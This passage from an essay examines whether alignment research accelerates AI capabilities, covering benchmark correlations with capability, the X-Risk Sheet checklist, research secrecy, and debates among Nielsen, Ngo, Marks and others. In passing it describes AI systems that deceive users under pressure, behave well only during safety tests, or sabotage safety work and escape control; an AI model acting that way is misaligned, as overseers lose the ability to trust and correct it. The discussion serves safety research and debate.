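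Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results, however, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Models are therefore improving faster at reaching a good answer cheaply than at finding a better one. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, which suit the models.

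The tasks include pre-training language models, modelling human preferences and aligning models against adversarial prompts. The multiplier is an average across these tasks, so it treats skill at choosing experiments as a single ability, useful for both alignment and capabilities research. This supports the objection to OpenAI's plan and draws attention to how companies divide the work.

### How much of the speed-up comes from alignment work

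Anthropic has published one snapshot of that division. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety took about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, and AI-driven research took about 12%. The figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which warns that they would probably change if companies agreed to slow down. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic stopped the check before METR had reached a conclusion.

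None of these sources estimates how much alignment work contributed to the acceleration. METR estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI, but not how much of AI's usefulness in research came from alignment techniques. Those techniques could matter a good deal, since an agent that ignores instructions or invents results is a poor research assistant.

The 6% figure can't settle it either, because computing power is a poor guide to influence. Training on 2,400 examples takes very little computing power but could bring a release forward by weeks, while a large safety audit might not speed up anything. A more direct test would be to run TasteVal on the early version of Opus 4.8 before and after training on those examples and compare the two multipliers.

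## Attempts to measure and limit the side effect

Few safety researchers have a leading model they can test before and after their own work, so they have mostly relied on methods that need fewer resources: a checklist for authors, a statistical test for benchmarks, and withholding some results.

### A checklist for safety papers

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) distinguished methods that only raise a model's score on a safety measure from methods that also make the model more capable in general. They called the extra capability a "capabilities externality" and doubted that methods producing it make anyone safer overall, because they thought greater intelligence could either help or harm safety.

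Anomaly detection is the ability to notice inputs unlike anything in the training data. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at it without any special effort, so a new method should get credit only for improvement beyond what its gain in accuracy would predict. Suppose ordinary models gain two points of anomaly detection for every point of accuracy. A method that adds three points of accuracy and six of detection only matches the trend, while one that adds three and ten beats it by four points.

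But the second method also added three points of accuracy, and there is no standard way to weigh those against the four points of extra safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore suggested that cautious researchers avoid improving general capabilities at all. Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside gave similar advice in a series of posts the same year.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also answered likely objections. To researchers who say they need more capable models to study long-term problems, they replied that many neglected problems don't require such models, and that the rest of the field will build them anyway. They also rejected the argument that the team with the purest motives should race ahead. They found it highly dubious that anyone could reliably keep a large lead, and thought the resources might do more good in safety research.

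To put this into practice, they designed an "X-Risk Sheet", a form with 15 questions that researchers can fill in and attach to a paper. Six of the questions concern the balance between safety and capabilities:

- How does the work improve safety more than general capabilities? (question 9)
- In what way might it speed up general capabilities or the arrival of existential risks? (10)
- Does it advance tasks that people usually count as capabilities research? (11)
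- Does it help with any of a long list of general goals? (12)
- Does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict the skill in humans? (13)
- Does it improve safety by way of improving other capabilities? (14)

The general goals in question 12 include "executing clear instructions", "helpfulness", reasoning and researching. InstructGPT would get a tick because its paper is titled "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback". Process supervision would get one for improving reasoning, and automated alignment researchers would get one for doing research. Hendrycks and Mazeika singled out the use of human preferences to train language models, arguing that users prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences can amount to making models smarter.

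This casts doubt on most competitive alignment work, though the form comes with a warning that no single answer is decisive. It also doesn't distinguish usefulness from underlying ability, so a method that makes a chatbot more polite can get the same tick as one that teaches it new mathematics.

Question 8 covers the opposite problem. Authors must tick it if their approach greatly reduces intelligence or economic value, because companies under competitive pressure would then probably not adopt it without regulation. A high alignment tax counts against a method under question 8 and a negative tax counts against it under question 12, so a method does best on these two questions if its tax is almost zero.

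None of the six questions is about whether someone else would have done the same work. Authors can still raise the point, as Hendrycks and Mazeika did in a sample sheet for Jiminy Cricket, a set of text adventure games they had helped create to test whether agents behave morally. To finish the experiments in reasonable time, the team had made GPT-2 generate text more efficiently in a popular software library. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledged this as a contribution to capabilities research but left question 12 unticked because other tools already offered similar speedups.

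### How researchers filled it in

In *The Expertise Problem*, a paper on RLHF, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) studied what happens when the people giving feedback know about different things. They simulated four teachers, each reliable in a different part of a task, and trained agents in two simple control environments. Sending each comparison to the most knowledgeable teacher raised the average final reward from 396 to 756 on one task and from 259 to 890 on the other.

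They wrote in their sheet that further progress on reward models may improve the most advanced systems and so hasten existential risk. It might also let people with less expertise train AI for antisocial purposes. They noted that researchers often describe such gains as "reducing the alignment tax", but thought the gains "plausibly contribute to hastening transformative AI". On balance, they expected better reward models to reduce existential risk, mainly by helping AI keep up on tasks that are hard to measure, such as alignment research. They said they were unsure about this, and they published the paper with its code.

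Hendrycks and Mazeika used their own form in two better-known papers that they wrote with others. *HarmBench* (2024) is a standard test of how well models refuse harmful requests when software automatically searches for ways around those refusals. Under question 10, the researchers conceded that such software could also find faults on ordinary tasks, which would make AI more reliable and increase the economic incentive to let it act on its own. This is close to what Critch feared in 2020. The *HarmBench* researchers judged that the benefit against malicious use currently outweighed this risk.

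*Representation Engineering* (2023) describes a way to find a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, and then push the activity along that direction. The paper argues that this doesn't broadly improve general capabilities, because the method leaves the underlying model unchanged and only nudges its behaviour. It names a political side effect, which is that companies and countries may race harder if people worry less about deceptive AI.

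Using a fixed model rules out fewer side effects than that answer suggests. RLHF also starts from a finished model and adjusts its behaviour, and people dispute how much commercial value this added to ChatGPT.

*A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) also concludes in its sheet that the work promotes safety on balance, though it concedes that people could direct capabilities toward bad ends more comprehensively.

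There is little sign that the form constrained anyone. The sheets in *The Expertise Problem*, *HarmBench* and *Representation Engineering* don't mention a dropped experiment or a withheld result. That is weak evidence, because a researcher who abandoned a project after answering the questions would have no paper to attach the sheet to. But authors who have finished a project have an incentive to judge it worthwhile, and nobody checks their answers. The form's main benefit may be that it led some authors to write down the best argument against their own work, as Daniels-Koch and Freedman did.

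### Correlating safety with capability

Two years later, Hendrycks and a larger group tried to replace judgment with measurement. Their paper, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety gains.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks covering such things as school mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark so that the average model scored 0 and the standard deviation was 1. A technique called principal component analysis then found the weighted sum that spreads the models out as widely as possible:

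capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is a model's rescaled score on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. This single number captured 71% of the variation across all 12 benchmarks. It was 4.58 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 and −7.56 for the half-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5.

Ren and colleagues then compared how the models ranked on this score and on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation:

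ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose that five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them differ by one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Ren and colleagues would report this as 80%. They also calculated each benchmark's correlation with the computing power used in training.

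| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising stronger AI | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, with AI judges chosen to match human preferences | 78.7% | 79.8% |
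| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two models | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Social bias when the facts are unclear | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The two that measure human preferences, which RLHF trains for, correlated with capability about as strongly as ordinary capability benchmarks do. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) had a correlation with capability between −28% and −43%.

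How closely a test's results track accuracy can depend more on the scoring method than on the test's subject. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. One common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it also rewards correct answers. A measure that isolates calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%.

Ren and colleagues recommended reporting each new safety benchmark's correlation with capability, and said developers should not claim safety progress based on a highly correlated benchmark. They also concluded that intuitive arguments are a poor guide to which research topics are distinct from capability, and called alignment theory a counterproductive way to set priorities.

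### What the correlations can show

A high correlation means that more capable models tend to do better on the safety benchmark. A capability externality runs in the opposite direction, from safety research to capability, and the method can't detect it. If RLHF added 20 points to every chat model's score on MT-Bench, the models would still rank in the same order and the correlation would not change.

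A low correlation doesn't rule out a side effect either, because it doesn't measure effects on sales, investment or the number of people entering the field. Jailbreak resistance, for example, doesn't rise with capability, but it is part of the control over a model's output that Habryka thought gave RLHF much of its commercial value.

The test is more informative about *a*, which is how much sooner a project brings adequate alignment. If a safety property improves whenever developers train a bigger model, they will probably get much of the improvement without help from safety researchers, so extra work on that property brings alignment forward very little. Ren and colleagues drew this lesson and advised researchers to work on problems that will persist as models grow. By this standard, sycophancy is a better target than common misconceptions.

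A high correlation between safety benchmark scores and general capability can also be a sign of success. Ren and colleagues pointed out that if developers widely adopt a safety technique, the most capable models may become the safest ones, and researchers can then move on to something else. Advocates of competitive alignment want this outcome. A single set of correlations can't show whether developers widely adopted a technique or the benchmark measured capability all along.

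Rank correlation also ignores the size of an improvement. A benchmark on which the best model scores 61 and the worst 60 can have the same correlation as one on which they score 90 and 10. Ren and colleagues sometimes also referred to a benchmark's "slope". However, a commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), their post about the paper, pointed out that the methods section never defined the term.

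A more direct test of a safety method's effect on ability would be to train the same model with and without it and measure both versions. OpenAI did roughly this when it gave GPT-4 exams before and after RLHF. Ren and colleagues considered a norm of judging safety methods on a fixed model, but thought researchers would ignore it whenever using a bigger model was an easier way to raise the score. They had seen this happen in work on image classifiers, where early measures that controlled for capability gave way to ones that didn't. Their objection concerns the results researchers publicize, so a researcher who wants to know a method's side effect can still run the comparison.

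### Later studies of safety benchmarks

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy, which makes it the kind of test Ren and colleagues had asked for. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. Larger models got more facts right but were no less likely to state falsehoods under pressure, so improving honesty seems to require more than scaling.

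Two studies from 2026 give reasons to be careful with such figures. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues examined four benchmarks for AI agents. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides which are unsafe. Across 20 models, balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe records equal weight, correlated at 0.71 with scores on a test of general knowledge. The share of safe records that a model recognized as safe correlated at only 0.16 with those scores, compared with 0.85 when the researchers had tested just nine models.

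They also found an apparent trade-off between two safety scores, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* are a more reliable sample, but several came from the same families, so they provide fewer than 26 independent cases.

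R-Judge's official score has a cruder flaw in that it rewards answering "unsafe" every time. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a program that does this scores 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that produced usable answers. A researcher who raised a model's score on R-Judge could therefore have made it answer "unsafe" more often without making it better at recognizing danger.

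In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety property often ranked the models quite differently. On average, benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly, sometimes negatively, with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks of their own kind. They caution that this may reflect the variety within a concept such as bias, and doesn't prove that any test was badly built. They did not control for general ability, which could drive results on many benchmarks at once.

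In 2024 Ren and colleagues criticized Google DeepMind for presenting results on part of the BBQ bias benchmark as a safety measure, although that part mostly tracked capability and BBQ's creators had included it only for comparison. This warning seems to have had little effect. Desai and colleagues later found that accuracy on BBQ behaves more like a measure of reasoning than of bias, and that it is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

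### Secrecy at MIRI and Conjecture

Checklists and correlations leave researchers to decide whether to publish, but some organizations have made secrecy the default. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, announced in November 2018 that most of its new results would stay internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. MIRI was trying to understand the basic principles of intelligent systems and worried that real insight might help people build them. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, also argued that its researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to check every idea for danger before pursuing it.

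In late 2020 MIRI said that the research it had kept secret had largely failed. Outsiders can't tell whether the secrecy kept anything dangerous from spreading. If the research produced little, secrecy prevented little harm, and it also stopped other researchers from spotting the problems sooner or learning from them afterwards.

Conjecture, an alignment company in London, published a policy on hazardous information in July 2022. The policy sorted information into secret, private and public, and restricted secret information to named individuals. This is more flexible than a single rule, but somebody has to classify an idea before anyone knows how valuable it is, and colleagues in the same office may be unable to build on each other's work.

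In the simple model, secrecy reduces *c*, the acceleration of dangerous capabilities, but it also reduces *a* if other alignment researchers could have used the result. Secrecy can't save more time than rivals would need to find the idea themselves.

One alignment researcher who withholds some work offers a partial answer to the loss of *a*. When an idea is important if true, and anyone building very powerful AI will have to discover it, alignment researchers can wait until somebody else publishes it and then build on it openly. But any alignment work that depends on the idea will start later, and that work may take years.

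An opponent of this caution argued that people worried about AI would do far more good if they stopped thinking about timelines and concentrated on reducing risk. The opponent believed that fear leads them to accept a vague possibility of harm while doubting an equally vague possibility of benefit. The researcher replied that some work speeds up AI a great deal for almost no safety benefit, and that people who decide in advance not to look for such cases can't recognize them. But the researcher also admitted finding these decisions stressful and never knowing whether they were right.

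### Whether to publish interpretability research

The argument over secrecy has been sharpest for interpretability, because engineers who understand a network may design a better one. Interpretability research has clearly influenced model design at least once. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a language model that spot a repeated pattern and continue it. Later that year, a Stanford-led team used a small test based on induction heads while designing H3, an alternative to the transformer. The team also used an older memory test with a similar purpose, so it might have reached a similar design without Anthropic's work.

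In April 2023 Soares wrote that he still supported interpretability research but didn't think all of it should stay public indefinitely. If researchers came to understand AI well enough to advance capabilities significantly, he wanted them to keep their findings private. The same month, alignment researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan responded to such worries by proposing that researchers share work widely if it had little potential to improve capabilities, and share riskier work first with a few trusted people and organizations.

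The proposal preserves some of the benefit of sharing but favours people who already have the right contacts. A student or academic outside those circles would see the most important results last. It also doesn't stop a trusted AI company from using a discovery it keeps private in its next model, in which case secrecy protects the company's lead more than it slows the field.

### Ideas that earned no credit

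Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) in Prague, has described what his group gave up by holding back ideas. At its first retreat, in early 2023, members discussed how language models were limited by having no scratchpad for thinking, like the pen and paper people use. They thought it obvious that models needed harnesses, software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. They also believed they understood why models would be weak at acting on their own and how to fix that. These looked like easy ways to advance capabilities, so the group wrote nothing about them and worked instead on the theory of agents made up of other agents.

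Kulveit says the group got roughly no credit for this. He thinks that if it had pursued the ideas, it might have grown and made its members richer and more famous. Instead, it had trouble keeping people and raising money from 2023 to 2025, although its funding has increased since.

The silence probably delayed very little. Researchers had published work on language model scratchpads in 2021, and AutoGPT, a popular program that let GPT-4 plan and act in a loop, appeared in March 2023. Kulveit's group could not easily have known how soon others would act, and a policy of restraint also has to cover ideas that turn out not to matter.

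In the discussion that followed, one researcher objected that Kulveit had left out the main point, which was that the more successful version of the group would, in expectation, have made its members and everyone they love die sooner. Kulveit agreed that people can resist money and status, but he doubted that most could do so for long. In his experience, the incentives gradually change what people believe, until they sincerely think that the work that brings these rewards is also the safe work. He argued that intelligence doesn't protect people from this, because more intelligent people produce cleverer justifications.

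Ngo hopes that small communities can learn to give credit for work that people chose not to do, but such choices are hard to verify, and one commenter pointed out that anyone can claim credit for not doing things. Another suggested publishing a hash of each withheld idea, a short code that doesn't reveal the text but lets the author prove having written it by revealing the text later. A third had considered this and given up, because showing that an idea was good would require writing it up properly and perhaps running experiments, which is a lot of effort for an idea one doesn't intend to use.

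## Is alignment research as a whole speeding up AI?

Kulveit's group held back a few ideas it thought risky and carried on with the rest of its alignment research. That makes sense if most alignment work speeds up AI only slightly. Michael Nielsen and Richard Ngo both think the problem affects much of the field. Nielsen argues that alignment research makes powerful AI easier to sell and leaves the main danger in place. Ngo argues that alignment research at the leading companies became so mixed up with capabilities research that the distinction between the two lost most of its meaning.

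### Safety that the market already pays for

*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) is the text of a talk, published in April with a postscript added in June to answer objections. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, refers to systems that outperform people at nearly every intellectual task and can act in the physical world. Nielsen thinks the basic danger is the power such systems confer, whether humans or the systems themselves use it.

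His main example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks an ASI for a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. The leaders of Aum Shinrikyo, a real cult in Japan, tried to bring about the apocalypse. The cult had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, and police found that it had enough sarin to kill over four million people. A well-aligned ASI would refuse to help, but its refusal wouldn't protect people for long if the cult could find another system that complied.

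Nielsen expects that it could, because armed forces and many open-source developers will want models without such limits, and people can remove them cheaply. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to be far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. Nielsen adds that understanding the world is a clear goal, whereas people will always disagree about which answers are too dangerous to give.

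How much this matters depends on what there is to discover. Nielsen thinks there may be a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy technology that could kill most or all of humanity. (Bostrom's original version of this idea, the Vulnerable World Hypothesis, also covers expensive and difficult technologies.) Nobody knows of such a recipe yet. If one exists, ASI could find it much sooner than human scientists would.

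Nielsen argues that alignment research lowers the risk that AI escapes human control but also brings catastrophic capabilities closer by making AI easier to commercialize. He cites RLHF's role in ChatGPT's success and expects later alignment techniques to help stronger systems succeed in the same way.

He calls alignment "market-supplied safety", because companies pay for it to sell their products. Nobody makes much money by stopping dangerous technologies from spreading, so too little of that work gets done. He therefore advises people to work on governance, a slowdown or new institutions, and to ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere. He believes many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, and says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

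### If loss of control is the larger risk

Nielsen's premise that alignment research speeds up AI is in tension with his premise that the market will always supply enough of it. If companies would have paid someone else to do the same work, then one researcher adds little to safety and does little to speed up AI. That supports his advice to work on something more neglected, but not the charge that today's alignment researchers are raising the risk of extinction, unless they are unusually hard to replace. The charge applies better to the people who developed RLHF before there was much of a market for it than to someone who joins a large alignment team now.

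Steve Byrnes, a safety researcher and colleague of Nielsen's, objected that if a single ASI comes to dominate the world, everything depends on whether it is aligned. Nielsen replied that alignment is still only part of making ASI safe, and that the market supplies it well. He also thinks alignment work has so far brought a dominant ASI closer in time while making it less likely that there will be only one.

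If Byrnes is right to worry more about control, alignment research may still speed up AI, since that depends on sales and investment, but it would also address the main danger. The claim that the market will supply alignment research would then be only partly true. Companies pay to fix faults that customers notice, and customers would notice nothing wrong with an AI that behaves well until it can escape.

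A rough calculation shows how much the size of the risk matters. Let L be the chance of a catastrophe through loss of control. An alignment project removes a fraction f of that risk, but by speeding up AI it adds an amount t to the total risk from all causes. The project is worthwhile if

f × L > t

With invented values of 5% for f and half a percentage point for t, the project breaks even when L is 10%. If L is 20%, the project removes one point of risk and adds half a point. If L is 4%, it removes only 0.2 points and does net harm. So the project can be worthwhile even if misuse of obedient AI is the larger danger, as long as the danger of losing control is large enough.

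The size of t depends on how much governments and other institutions would achieve with extra time. Nielsen compares their task to fire safety, where safe matches are no substitute for safe buildings. People have been improving fire defences for millennia, yet in 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection and still lost $55 billion to fire. The comparison shows why aligned systems alone may not be enough. It is weaker as an argument against a small speed-up, because a few more weeks would add little to defences that take millennia to build.

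Nielsen also gives a reason for hope. Someone in 5000 BCE who heard that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power would probably have predicted ruin, but laws and institutions improved. He thinks it would be foolish to rely on that happening again in time. He admits that he has no complete plan, and that people working on defences will increasingly need AI themselves, which strengthens the companies he wants to weaken.

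### Ngo's case against the field

In *What just happened?* (August 2026), Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, makes an argument that doesn't depend on any particular view of misuse. He isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because he doubts he can do such large calculations reliably. He is confident, though, that people can't be trusted with great power if they keep producing the opposite of what they intend, which he calls "pessimization".

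Ngo thinks the trouble began when alignment researchers started to justify projects by their expected consequences. To do that, they had to guess what would have happened without each project. There are so many possible answers that a person with money, prestige or a sense of importance at stake can usually find a flattering one. Other researchers were reluctant to criticize powerful people, so weak arguments went unchallenged. He calls this combination "pragmatic alignment". He includes himself in the criticism. He once voted down a post about the field's failure to criticize AI companies, and thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He also says that being close to power was a large part of why he took a job there.

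Ngo's evidence from OpenAI is mostly the history of RLHF, GPT-3 and WebGPT. His first example from DeepMind is Shane Legg, who gave talks about the risks of AGI before co-founding the company. As of 2018, Legg had recently set up two teams, one to work on AGI safety and another to work on AGI itself, which some staff nicknamed the "danger team". Ngo also points out that Irving's Sparrow project, which its paper presented as alignment research, was important for the development of Gemini, Google's main family of models.

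According to a commenter who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018, the company advised researchers to answer questions about existential risk by calling such fears science-fiction alarmism and saying that its AI would be safe by design. Changing this advice took months of internal lobbying. The commenter blamed middle layers of the organization, not its leaders. This account supports Ngo's picture of people avoiding conflict, though it concerns what researchers could say in public more than how they chose their projects.

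Ngo's example from Anthropic is the company's first paper, about an attempt to train a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant. No such general assistant was available to study, so Anthropic built one to have something to align. Ngo finds it absurd that the company described building this assistant, Claude's predecessor, as tackling alignment directly. He also thinks Anthropic now relies on AI for so much of its checking that it can't reliably tell whether its current models are deceiving it.

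He complains that "harmless" also brought political censorship into alignment. By his count, three of the six kinds of harm that Anthropic listed in an early paper on testing models were plainly ideological, such as producing offensive text. That describes only part of the work, since Anthropic's constitutional training also covered requests for help with crimes.

Ngo expects the pattern to continue and gives two examples. He predicts that research on judging answers that no program can check will be good enough to produce training data for current models but not to supervise much stronger ones. His other example is automated alignment research, which he says could easily have invented reasoning models if companies had started it a few years earlier.

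Ngo is right that alignment and capability overlap, but he goes too far in saying that the distinction has lost most of its meaning. Anthropic's harmlessness training made its assistant less helpful, and the fixes its automated researchers found in 2026 seem to have made models worse at following instructions. Larger models also know more facts without becoming more honest under pressure. These results would be very surprising if alignment and capability were nearly the same thing.

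His evidence about motives is harder to weigh. If the mistakes were honest, some should have been toward too much caution, but almost all the decisions he describes led toward larger models and more influence. However, the people he describes chose to work at AI companies. More cautious people mostly stayed away, so the decisions would look one-sided even if everyone who made them was sincere.

The argument also has a gap. Saying that researchers produced the opposite of what they wanted implies that their work did more harm than good, but Ngo says he can't calculate whether it did. He can still show that people reasoned badly and failed to correct each other, but bad reasoning sometimes has good results.

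### What Ngo would put in its place

Ngo no longer wants to promote "alignment research" as a cause, though he still thinks the alignment problem is real and extremely important. He compares someone who claims to help on the margin to an investor who sees a bubble but plans to sell just before it bursts. Both plans depend on what everyone else does, and both make the bubble bigger.

Ngo would have people choose as if they were deciding for a much larger group. Suppose ten researchers are considering a commercially useful project that any nine of them could finish. If none of them joined, the industry would take a year longer to finish it. Each correctly reasons that staying away would change nothing if the other nine join, so all ten join and the industry gains a year. Under Ngo's rule, each would count the whole year. This could overstate their effect, because if another company would in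 fact have finished the project two months later, the ten together sped up the industry by only two months.

Ngo also wants people to state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to admit it when those beliefs turn out to be false. He thinks that if Amodei had publicly discussed an intention to keep Anthropic from advancing capabilities, employees and outsiders could have responded when the company began advancing them. As far as he knows, nobody at Anthropic has publicly resigned over the change.

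Finally, Ngo looks for people who have given up money, prestige or power. One of his examples is Janus, an independent researcher who knew about chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning, more than a year before it became common. As Ngo understands it, she didn't publicize the technique widely because she worried about speeding up AI. Kulveit's experience shows how little reward there is for such restraint.

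Ngo instead wants research that aims at deep scientific understanding. In the comments he said he did not want to forbid questions about capabilities. He praised research on double descent, a puzzling pattern in how errors change as networks grow, even though it is more relevant to capabilities than to alignment. He also praised Anthropic's work on induction heads, which later influenced model design. So his standard might produce better science and more honest scientists, but it would not prevent capability externalities.

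### Marks's reply

Sam Marks of Anthropic gave the most detailed reply to Ngo. He said he was following much the same policy as Christiano and Leike, and that he ought to change it if their work had made things worse. He declined to argue that this time would be different. But he thought Ngo had counted the commercial effects and assumed the safety benefits were close to zero.

Marks's case for those benefits rests on a plan to develop AI in stages. Each generation has to be safe enough not to take over or sabotage safety work, and useful enough to help make the next one safe. If the plan has any chance of working, small improvements matter a lot. For example, if there are ten generations and each has a 95% chance of going well, the chance that all ten go well is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Raising each generation's chance to 97% raises the overall chance to about 74%.

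That calculation treats each generation as a separate risk, which Ngo's answer gives a reason to doubt. He said a company has no reliable signal of how close its models are to taking over, so its plan can seem to work until it fails. He compared the company to a British governor of India, badly outnumbered and safe only while the population stays divided. Copies of one model are not divided like that, and he thinks training them all to have the same strong character may help them cooperate. If a hidden flaw passes from each generation to the next, better behaviour on the surface does not raise the chance of success.

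Marks also denied that he was trying to help Anthropic beat its rivals. His test is whether he would be glad for every AI developer to have his results. But he admitted that he had been publishing less. Some of the work was dull or involved company secrets, and some of it also made models more commercially valuable. To publish that last part, he would have to argue with colleagues who cared more about winning the commercial race or worried about speeding up competitors. This is unusually direct evidence of a capability externality, because people at Anthropic evidently consider some alignment results valuable enough to keep from other companies.

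Marks also conceded that companies can often assign alignment work on products to researchers who aren't especially worried about safety. This work therefore competes with capabilities work for the same people, and a safety researcher who does it is easier to replace. He still thinks that many safety researchers should spend some time on it, because they learn how training works in practice and can then put new safety methods into use quickly.

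Ngo had compared AI development to the lead-up to the First World War. Marks offered a version he thought closer to his own position, in which engineers improve the aim of weapons to spare civilians, knowing that this also makes their army more effective. Ngo liked the comparison and extended it: people who want to prevent a great war join weapons laboratories in 1905, and their accurate weapons attract hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. Improving weapons then becomes the normal career for anyone who wants to prevent the war. Marks's engineers may still be saving lives, but whether they do so overall depends on whether better weapons make war more likely or larger, and the comparison can't settle the equivalent question for AI.

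### Problems that companies will and won't solve

Raemon, replying to Marks, suggested sorting alignment work by whether companies would do it unprompted. The distinction comes from Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, who calls a safety problem "legible" if it is easy to see and understand, and "illegible" if it isn't. A chatbot that insults customers is a legible problem, while an AI that recognizes safety tests and behaves well only during them is a much less legible one, at least until somebody notices.

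Companies have their own reasons to solve legible problems, so solving one early mostly speeds up the company. Raemon therefore assumes by default that commercially useful safety work is probably worse than useless, unless someone can give a specific reason to think otherwise, such as its effect on a company's culture or on regulation. Work on hidden problems might mostly fail too, but even a record of dead ends would be useful once the problems become visible.

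One commenter accepted only a weaker version of this, arguing that the more visible a problem is, the more likely companies are to spend money on it or governments are to demand a delay, so an extra researcher matters less than it seems. The commenter concluded that exposing hidden problems is especially valuable, and that most of Anthropic's technical staff would probably have a lot more impact working for outside or government evaluators.

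This is a better guide than Nielsen's advice for people who worry mainly about loss of control. Nielsen recommends work that the market doesn't pay for, which he thinks rules out most alignment research. But technical research on hidden deception may be just as unprofitable as work on treaties, so by Nielsen's own reasoning it deserves more people.

However, research can turn a hidden problem into a visible one. If a researcher shows convincingly that a model deceives its users, companies have a reason to fix the problem, and once they have, they can sell the model for more sensitive work. Exposing problems therefore also speeds up AI eventually, though it may cause a delay first. The benefit is greater if companies have to fix the underlying cause than if they can train the model to pass the test that exposed it.

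### Whether alignment researchers should leave AI companies

In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander attacked a position he named SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander defined it to include the view that employees who worry about alignment should quit AI companies even if they work on alignment. Alexander would most like a worldwide pause. If that fails, he wants the companies that take alignment seriously to be well ahead of the rest, so that they can stop near the point of danger and use their lead to work on safety.

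On that fallback plan, a capability externality can be an advantage, because alignment research that improves a careful company's products may extend its lead. But this works only if the benefit stays inside the company, and RLHF spread through published papers and people changing jobs. A speedup that every company shares shortens the lead. If the leader is six months ahead and every company starts to work 20% faster, the second company needs only five months to reach the leader's current position.

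Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected in *Contra Scott on SURA* that the plan amounts to open racing, since both involve the good side building dangerous AI first. He cited Alexander's own earlier distinction between weapons that work better for people who are in the right, such as logical argument, and weapons that work equally well for anyone. Many alignment techniques are of the second kind. For instance, a model's owner can use AI feedback to train it to follow whatever principles they write down.

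Alexander replied that he too prefers bargains that benefit everyone. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes him as saying that his first choice is a pause by everyone, including governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He accepted that those companies might fail to agree on one. Mowshowitz grants that a worldwide pause may well not happen and that the fallback plan therefore matters. But he doubts that a few more resignations would hurt that plan, and he expects that reasonable calls to stop would help even the fallback.

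*Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) separates the question of whether to take an alignment job from the question of whether alignment research does harm. Halberstadt argues that if someone turns down an alignment job at a leading company, an equally good engineer who doesn't care about existential risk will take it. The company would move just as fast, but the replacement's work would be more likely to cover up faults in existing models than to help with stronger ones. He also thinks that people have more influence inside a company than outside it, and that resigning draws more attention than refusing to apply. He recommends that employees announce in advance what would make them leave.

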